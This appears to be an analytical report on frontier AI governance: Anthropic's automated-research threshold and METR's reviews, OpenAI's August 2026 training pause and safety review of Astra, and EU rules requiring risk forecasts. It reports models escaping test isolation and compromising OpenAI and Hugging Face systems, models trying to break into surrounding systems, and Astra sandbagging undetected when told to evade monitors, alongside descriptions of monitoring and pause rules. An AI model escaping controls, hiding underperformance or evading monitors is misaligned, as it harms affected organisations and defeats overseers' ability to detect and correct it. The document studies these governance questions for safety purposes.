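CoBench has an advantage over the survey because it measures what models do on real problems. But Anthropic still had to choose the 85% by judgement. It also left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so the scores understate the share of the company's problems that the models can solve. If Anthropic had removed 40% of the original problems for this reason, and Model 2 could solve all of those, Model 2 would solve about 78% of the full set.

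The hardest judgement was whether AI had doubled the pace of progress. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

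METR reviewed the August report in two stages. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic again had a right of veto, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

METR had much more access for the research section. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic had last rewritten that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the report covers. Mowshowitz considers the new wording acceptable, though harder to follow. He argues more generally that a company should need much stronger reasons to relax a rule that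 may be about to apply.

Greater access did not give the public much more evidence. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that the material could help other AI developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement for much of the assessment, which is still better than having only Anthropic's.

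*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the assessment found AI abilities at Anthropic improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). AI doing AI research probably caused most of the increase. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the confidential version. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

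Anthropic intends the threshold as an early warning, so it can be crossed while catastrophic risk is still low. The company is most worried about effective computing power growing by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion within a year, compared with a factor of 81 in the example of doubled progress.

The difference between a true figure of 1.97 and one of 2.03 barely affects the danger, but it can decide whether external review is compulsory. If the central estimate was 1.97 and the uncertainty was as wide as in METR's later assessment, there was about a 47% chance that the pace had already doubled. Anthropic believed its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would lower that chance somewhat. Telling Anthropic's board, the Trust and the public that the chance was "perhaps 40%" would have given them a much better basis for deciding what to do than "not yet".

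## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the training pause of August 2026

Anthropic relies on a written risk report that two executives approve. OpenAI adds a standing committee, the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the evidence about a model and advises the company's leaders. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that, for the first time, it had paused part of its training over safety (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). By then one of its internal tests had harmed another company, so it isn't clear whether the review or the incident led to the pause.

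### The path of a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It is meant to prevent severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people being killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

Each ability has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI needs safeguards while it is still developing the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

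| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities report | OpenAI staff | Compile the test results |
| Review of capabilities | Safety Advisory Group | Decides that the model has crossed a threshold, has not crossed it or needs deeper testing |
| Safeguards report | OpenAI staff | List how severe harm could happen, the safeguards against it, how well they work and the remaining risk |
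| Review of safeguards | Safety Advisory Group | Recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards |
| Decision | Chief executive or a delegate | Approves or rejects the recommendation |
| Oversight | Safety and Security Committee of the board | Can review the decision, which the board can reverse |

OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who has the final say within the group. The group is supposed to make recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. The leaders can decide without the group, because OpenAI did not want it to be able to "filibuster". This rule prevents the group from delaying an urgent safety measure, but it also lets the leaders release a model before the group has finished its review. Only the board can then overrule the leaders, and the board depends largely on them for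 information.

Google DeepMind's review bodies have more formal power than OpenAI's group, which can only make recommendations. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, when a model reaches an alert threshold, internal bodies must review and approve a response plan. But Google DeepMind named three possible bodies (its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council) without specifying which would handle a particular case. All three are internal, which is also the main weakness of OpenAI's group. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the companies' policies stated an intention to explore oversight by boards or third parties, rather than a requirement for it.

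For each major release, OpenAI promises to publish what it tested, the results for each ability and its reasons for releasing the model. If the model is above the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may summarise or redact any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. It does not promise to publish the two reports, the group's membership or its recommendation, so outsiders may not be able to tell whether the leaders followed the group's advice. Employees can request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. The public may hear nothing about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

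This version dates from April 2025 and was still in force when OpenAI assessed Astra. OpenAI presented it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as having stronger requirements for reducing risk, and does not appear to have published a newer version by mid-November 2026. The company also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which refers to European law, but it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks.

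OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold. It first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and six months later it had one that was possibly Critical. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique of the 2025 version, had objected to OpenAI's decision to stop tracking models' ability to persuade people, warning that a company needs to evaluate risks "long before they become problems". The warning also fits what happened in cybersecurity.

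### What OpenAI paused, and for how long

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity tests in which OpenAI models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, another AI company. The incident became public in July 2026. In early August, OpenAI found evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the incident, might have reached the Critical threshold.

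OpenAI responded with several overlapping restrictions. Most concerned reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the incident | Stopped running frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored this work case by case |
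| Following the incident | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
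| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the pause to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards, according to the company's statement of 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

It gave no start date for the hold on the largest run, but the hold lasted at least ten days, from 18 to 28 August. OpenAI later wrote that it had held back larger runs "for longer" than the two-week pause. If the hold and the pause began together, the hold lasted more than three weeks.

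According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the run after adding safety and security requirements. The main changes were better isolation from the internet, wider monitoring and more training to keep the models within their instructions. OpenAI did not give a measurable standard that the run had to meet, so outsiders can't check whether it was ready to restart.

OpenAI did publish some test results for Astra. In one test modelled on the incident, it gave models very hard or impossible tasks and checked whether they tried to break into surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of tests. If there were 100, a model that tries 3% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of not trying in any of them. The restarted run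 was also for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently.

Other results weaken the case for relying on monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on an evaluation without being caught. OpenAI had not found Astra doing this on its own, and judged it less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions overall. But a model that can hide deliberate underperformance could make a future capabilities report misleading.

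### What the review found and what it missed

The review process worked best in assessing Astra's abilities. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI announced this the next day, before releasing the model. It then restricted work on Astra without waiting for proof, as Anthropic had done with Claude Opus 4.

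"Cannot rule out" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. Either would justify better isolation, but a long halt might be worthwhile only at the higher figure. OpenAI published no probability, so nobody can score its early judgement against the Critical rating it gave Astra 25 days later.

The review of Astra could not have found the failure that the incident revealed, because that failure concerned the conditions in which OpenAI tested its other models. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, not on every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that nobody was monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

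This was partly a forecasting error. The framework mostly applies to models that OpenAI is about to deploy. It covers a model during development if the company's "forecasts and threat models" suggest that it might pose a severe risk. A model whose abilities OpenAI underestimates can therefore miss both monitoring and early review, even though such models need them most.

OpenAI had foreseen the danger in general terms, warning in its 2025 framework that a model able to bypass isolation or monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. The framework required protection against misaligned models at the High threshold in cybersecurity, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include a test. It also gave safety drills less priority than before, favoring continuous red teaming of safeguards. A drill in which someone played an escaped model might have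 shown that nobody was watching.

Testing was dangerous partly because OpenAI, like Anthropic, had reduced its models' safeguards to test realistically what an attacker could do with the models. OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the stronger safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

In biology, a committee normally reviews a hazardous experiment before it starts. OpenAI's main decision point came after the company had trained the model and run the risky tests, but before release.

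### Who made the decision

Under the framework, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI did not mention the group in any of its four main statements about Astra between 7 August and 3 September, and referred to the decision-makers only as "we". The group may well have reviewed the evidence, but the statements do not show what it recommended or whether the leaders agreed.

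It also became less clear who was preparing the evidence. The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), the newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI described the change as streamlining.

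OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. The two accounts largely match on who does the work but differ on whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, moved to studying the effects of AI that improves itself.

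Putting risk specialists closer to the engineers could help them notice problems earlier and get them fixed. It could also make it harder for them to object to a colleague's product, and leave nobody responsible for dangers that span several areas of risk. The July incident was one of these, because it combined hacking skill with the ability to work for long periods without direction. A shared head of safety could combine the evidence, but OpenAI's previous head of safety had left in July, so the new arrangement had to handle its hardest case almost immediately.

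About a week after the reorganisation, OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical. This is some evidence that the work continued, although much of the preparation may have happened under the old arrangement.

### Testing under time pressure

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models, instead of the months it had previously allowed. GPT-4 had gone through six months of safety work before its release in 2023. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) links that month's revision of the framework to growing pressure on AI companies to release models quickly.

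OpenAI's answer was to automate more of the testing. It argued in the framework that it could now improve models more often, and so needed evaluations that could keep up. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* gives the same reason. OpenAI would still check the automated results with "deep dives", such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies.

Automation is a good reply to the complaint that testing takes fewer days, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, but a weaker reply to the complaint that people have less time to look for something unexpected. Every model covered by the framework must go through the automated tests, but if the results are below the warning level, the Safety Advisory Group can decide that nothing more is needed.

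Suppose that the automated tests miss 10% of the models that have crossed a threshold, and that experts would catch 80% of those. If experts test every model, OpenAI misses 2%. If they test only the models that the automated tests flag, it misses all 10%, however good the experts are.

Astra's results show why both automated and expert testing matter. The model scored 100% on an automated test of exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI worried that it had seen some of the answers in training, so staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. These attacks were much closer to the definition of the Critical threshold than a test score was.

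OpenAI had its warning after a few days of evaluations but needed another 25 days to reach a firm conclusion. A company that allowed only a week for testing could have received the same warning without finding out whether it was right. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it Critical, but had been strengthening the safeguards since at least 7 August.

Competition can affect OpenAI's safeguards as well as its schedule. The framework lets OpenAI lower them if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, conclude that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the rival's. These conditions are reasonable, but OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met them.

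### Whether the review stopped the work

OpenAI presented the August measures as a response to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. According to Forlini, the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In a later account, OpenAI linked the two-week pause more closely to the incident, describing how it paused the training afterwards to strengthen the systems in which models train.

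Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. OpenAI also delayed the release and initially limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. The review therefore affected decisions about when to release the model and what customers could use. The published account of the GPT-4 forecasts does not show that they affected any decision.

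It is much less certain that the review could have stopped the largest training run if the incident had not happened. OpenAI was already rebuilding its research systems when the Astra results arrived, so pausing was less disruptive and easier to justify than it would have been a month earlier. There is no case to compare this with, because OpenAI has not had a Critical model without an incident just before it.

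The framework's strictest rule was never clearly tested either. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Between 7 August and 1 September, OpenAI considered Astra only possibly Critical and continued some of the work under tighter security. When it confirmed the rating, four days after restarting the large run, it also announced that the safeguards were sufficient.

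This sequence is defensible because OpenAI began adding protections before it was sure they were required. But it also meant that no formal finding ever required a strict halt. The case is good evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay of several weeks for safety, but weak evidence that the Safety Advisory Group could impose a delay that OpenAI's leaders did not want.

### Stopping by default

The new monitoring system has a clearer rule for stopping than the framework does. Automated detectors check a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and the staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

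This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. Suppose an unnecessary pause costs $100,000 and letting a real escape continue would cost $10 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds 1%, and few teams could show in half an hour that the chance is lower. A rule agreed beforehand also spares a junior researcher from having to persuade an executive at night to stop an expensive run.

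The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it watches, and its benefit is harder to measure. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access in September, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The August measures had not fully isolated the models. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. The second pause therefore began about three weeks after the large run had restarted.

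OpenAI has since proposed moving the review earlier. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The goal is a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-backed argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use such arguments. OpenAI called this an aspiration and was still writing a framework to put it into practice.

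By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company describes isolating models during research, testing their alignment before internal use and protecting against misuse after release. Since Astra, a model has had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff can use it, a decision gate that the 2025 framework did not have.

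In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The arrangements cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders may soon see more of the evidence as a result, but how much will depend largely on what the assessors can publish, as with external review at Anthropic. The assessors could answer the main question left open by the August pause if OpenAI let them report what the Safety Advisory Group recommended and whether the company's leaders followed it.

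## European rules that require AI companies to forecast risk

GSK, Google and Anthropic decided for themselves whether to collect forecasts. AI companies that sign a European code of practice must estimate when their models will reach a more dangerous level of ability and give the estimates to a regulator. The regulator may therefore have useful estimates, but the public has seen hardly any.

### How a voluntary code relates to the law

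The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harms that could spread widely through the European market or society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (*Global AI Governance Overview*, 2025). The chairs who led the drafting of the code of practice assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years (*AI Act Documents*, artificialintelligenceact.eu).

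The Act leaves companies to decide how to meet these duties. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out one way. The European Commission (2025) accepts that companies can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act, but signing the code is not conclusive proof of compliance. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, while companies that don't sign must show compliance some other way. A company can avoid the forecasting duty by not signing, but it still has to assess its risks.

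### What a company has to forecast

A signatory first divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be one that the company's current model has not reached. Every signatory must cover four risks named in the code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

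Under Measure 1.1, the company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, if its best model is at tier 2 for cyberattacks, it must estimate when it will have one at tier 3.

| Part of the forecast | What the code requires | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A model exceeds the highest tier reached so far | Where to set the tiers |
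| Form | An estimate of the timeline | Whether to give a time range or a probability distribution |
| Evidence | A justification, with assumptions and uncertainties | Whether to use surveys or forecasts made with other companies |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office gets the full text within five business days of its approval | How much of it the public summary includes |

A time range without a probability is hard to score. If a company writes "one to four years" and crosses the tier after ten months, nobody can tell how likely it had thought this was. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) offers a better form, in which the company fills in the probability of exceeding the tier within a stated number of months and the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing so. METR also suggests a tier that outsiders could test, in which a model solves half of the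 hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

The percentages would be useful for planning as well as scoring. Suppose stronger security takes 12 months to build, and the company estimates a 10% chance of reaching the next tier within nine months. There is then at least a 10% chance that the model will be ready before the security. The company should start building the security now if the extra cost of not waiting is less than 10% of the loss that starting now would prevent if the model were ready first.

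The code gives companies some reason to learn from their errors, but doesn't explicitly require them to score old forecasts. Each company must review its framework at least once a year and, after releasing a model, make "best efforts" to collect information for its timeline estimates. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin that accounts for uncertainties such as the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company whose models had repeatedly reached risk tiers earlier than it expected should therefore use a wider margin.

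The code requires companies to estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. *Global AI Governance Overview* criticises the code for requiring quantitative risk indicators without explaining how to turn its requirements into working risk management. The criticism about the missing explanation is fair, but the code requires fewer numbers than the paper suggests.

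### Combining the companies' forecasts

On 27 March 2026 the Commission discussed these forecasts with a taskforce of the code's signatories. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes the duty to forecast as a proposal at that meeting, but the duty had been in the code since July 2025. The newer idea was to combine estimates from different companies into an aggregate forecast for the whole industry, which CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants considered.

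Pooling forecasts helps because each company knows its own plans but little about its rivals'. Anthropic's promises to delay development, for example, depend partly on what its competitors have, which it often can't tell. A pooled forecast could also protect a company that expects to reach a dangerous tier soon and doesn't want to be the only one to say so. This requires a reasonable number of contributors, because if there were only two, each could work out the other's estimate from the average.

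The companies would have to forecast the same event before their predicted dates could be meaningfully averaged. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's top tier covers models that can attack many well-protected systems without human help, while Google's critical level covers models that help people enough to add to the expected harm from serious attacks.

Someone would then have to decide what the combined number should measure. Suppose five companies each forecast a 20% chance that they will reach a common tier within a year. The average is 20%, but a government preparing for the first such model needs the chance that at least one company will reach the tier. If the five outcomes are independent, that chance is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If a single technical advance would bring all five companies to the tier together, it is still 20%. Better averaging, such as the methods from the intelligence tournaments,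 would not settle this. The companies would also need to forecast how closely their progress is linked, or directly forecast the chance that at least one of them will reach the tier.

CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that the taskforce met again on 17 July and discussed how information about the real use of models could support risk assessments. Such information could help show when a model had reached a tier, which someone must establish before any forecast can be scored.

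Outsiders have started to publish their own forecasts. In September, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard where a group of AI models forecasts catastrophic events. The AI Office could compare these forecasts with companies' views of the danger. But the dashboard doesn't forecast when a particular company will cross a particular risk tier, which is what the code calls for, and only the company knows what it is training.

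### What the companies have published

OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. It is the public summary of the company's European framework and also covers a Californian law on AI transparency. It defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a much lower bar than in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

The OpenAI summary has three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. Its approach to harmful manipulation is still exploratory and has no tiers. The summary gives no date, range or probability for reaching any tier, and doesn't state which tiers the company's models have already reached. The full version may contain this information, but nobody outside OpenAI and the AI Office can score any forecasts in it.

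A published forecast would soon have been tested. OpenAI describes tier 3 for cyberattacks in almost the same words as its Critical threshold, and it rated Astra Critical 96 days after publishing the summary. If OpenAI had forecast only a 10% chance of this within six months, it should have explained why the figure was so low, though a single event can't show whether the company forecasts well.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. In April, Google added a lower set of levels for significant but less severe risks. Neither set's definitions include dates or probabilities.

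Google's alert thresholds are a kind of short-range forecast, however, because they are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If Google published every alert, outsiders could count how many were followed by a model reaching the critical level, and how often a model reached it without an alert. They still couldn't score a probability, because the alerts don't give one. Google can also move an alert threshold if it concludes that a model is still far from the critical level, so a fair count would have to include the alerts that led to such changes.

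Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists its thresholds without dates and leaves any further regulatory requirements to other documents. Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) introduces the main such document, a framework that has tiers for similar risks and is also meant for regulations outside California. The announcement doesn't say when the company expects to reach those tiers.

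Anthropic did publish a different kind of dated forecast in March 2025, before the code was finished. It told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that, among other abilities, match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make the forecast testable and explains why its author is sceptical. The forecast gives a range of dates but no probability, and people could disagree for years about whether a system had matched a Nobel Prize winner. It also concerns AI in general rather than one of Anthropic's own tiers. As of early December 2026, the forecast period is still under way, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong.

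| Forecast | Date, range or probability | Could outsiders score it? | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's public summary, May 2026 | None | No | A model reached the top cyber tier within 96 days |
| Google's alert thresholds, April 2026 | A warning that a level may be near | Partly, if Google published every alert | No public record of all alerts |
| Anthropic's "powerful AI", March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027, no probability | Only after agreeing on a test | Period still open |

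According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, Anthropic has since acknowledged in a share filing that it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. If that threshold is also a tier in its European framework, the AI Office can now check Anthropic's earlier forecast.

### Evaluators, responsibilities and risk culture

The value of a forecast depends on how well someone can judge whether a model has reached a tier, so it matters who tests the models. The code normally requires companies to involve independent evaluators before release. According to METR's summary, a company may do without them if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed, or if an early search finds nobody qualified. The evaluators must not depend on the company financially, and the company must not control their conclusions.

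After releasing a model, a signatory must give enough outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and, where one exists, a version with the fewest safeguards. It must also show them the models' written reasoning if available. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. This is a much stronger guarantee than METR had in its reviews for Anthropic, because Anthropic could veto publication. The comparison is inexact, though, since METR was reviewing the company's own reports, while the 30-day limit applies to tests of released models.

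Samwald and colleagues also describe a division of responsibilities that the AI Office will presume to be adequate:

| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Managing the risks themselves | Executives who run research or products |
| Monitoring this work and carrying out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products |
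| Checking that the whole process works | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate |

The third row matters most for forecasting. A head of research who predicts that a dangerous tier is close may be predicting a delay to their own project, as a drug team may when it doubts its own drug. A separate risk executive has less to lose, though the research staff still supply most of the facts. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversees risk for European purposes, but it may have less influence over a training run than the parent company's leaders do.

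Signatories must also promote a "healthy risk culture". The code lists possible signs, including incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, staff who can challenge decisions, and anonymous surveys in which employees say they are comfortable raising concerns. These are examples, so a company doesn't have to run such a survey. The survey would also be an incomplete measure, because staff who feel free to speak may still share their managers' optimism. If it also asked staff to estimate the probability of reaching each risk tier within a year, the company could compare their answers with its official forecast and the outcome.

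The code's most useful record of decisions is the report that a company must normally give the AI Office by the time it releases a model. The company must explain how it decided to go ahead, whether outside evaluators' findings influenced the decision, and what would invalidate its reasoning. The AI Office might therefore be able to tell whether a review changed a release, which outsiders could not tell about reviews by OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. Companies have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

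### Whether compulsion produces honest forecasts

The main argument for requiring forecasts is that organisations often avoid writing down numbers. US intelligence agencies ran an accurate prediction market for ten years but hardly used it in their reports. GSK's elicitation lasted partly because its boards required the results. The code creates a similar requirement from outside the company. If a company's competitors sign too, the code also reduces the disadvantage of being the only one to admit that a dangerous model is close.

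The argument against requiring forecasts is that a frank one can create legal problems for the company that makes it. If a company can reasonably foresee that its risks will soon be unacceptable, the code requires it to take measures before proceeding, so a company that predicts this may have to slow down or spend more. If it does neither, the AI Office can use its forecast as evidence. Karnofsky described similar pressure on Anthropic's staff to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

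Suppose a company believes the chance of reaching the next tier within a year is 40%, but reports 15% to avoid questions. Its expected Brier score worsens by (0.40 − 0.15)², or about 0.06. This has no consequences for the company if nobody calculates the score, while an honest answer might create months of work. A very wide time range, such as "six months to ten years", is even safer for the company because it is almost never wrong.

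The rules give companies some protection when they forecast risk. The AI Office must keep the information confidential, and the code allows for statements about future developments to change. An honest forecast that turns out wrong should therefore not count as a breach in itself. A company has less protection if it correctly forecasts a risk but fails to prepare for it, which is the case a cautious lawyer would worry about most.

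The public documents don't show which effect is stronger. OpenAI's summary is vague, as critics of compulsory forecasts would expect, while Anthropic gave its date voluntarily when it was trying to influence US policy. But OpenAI also has a commercial reason to keep its timelines private, since a tier forecast could reveal when its next model is due. Its confidential forecast may be much more precise.

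The AI Office could test the companies' forecasts by asking every signatory to fill in a form like METR's and scoring the answers a year later. If ten companies each gave a probability for the four named risks, it would have 40 forecasts a year. If these averaged 10%, it should expect about four threshold crossings. Twelve would suggest that the companies had underestimated the risks, although a single advance that affected several of them could account for part of the excess. The AI Office could publish the combined record without revealing any company's plans, and ask for wider safety margins from companies that had repeatedly been surprised.
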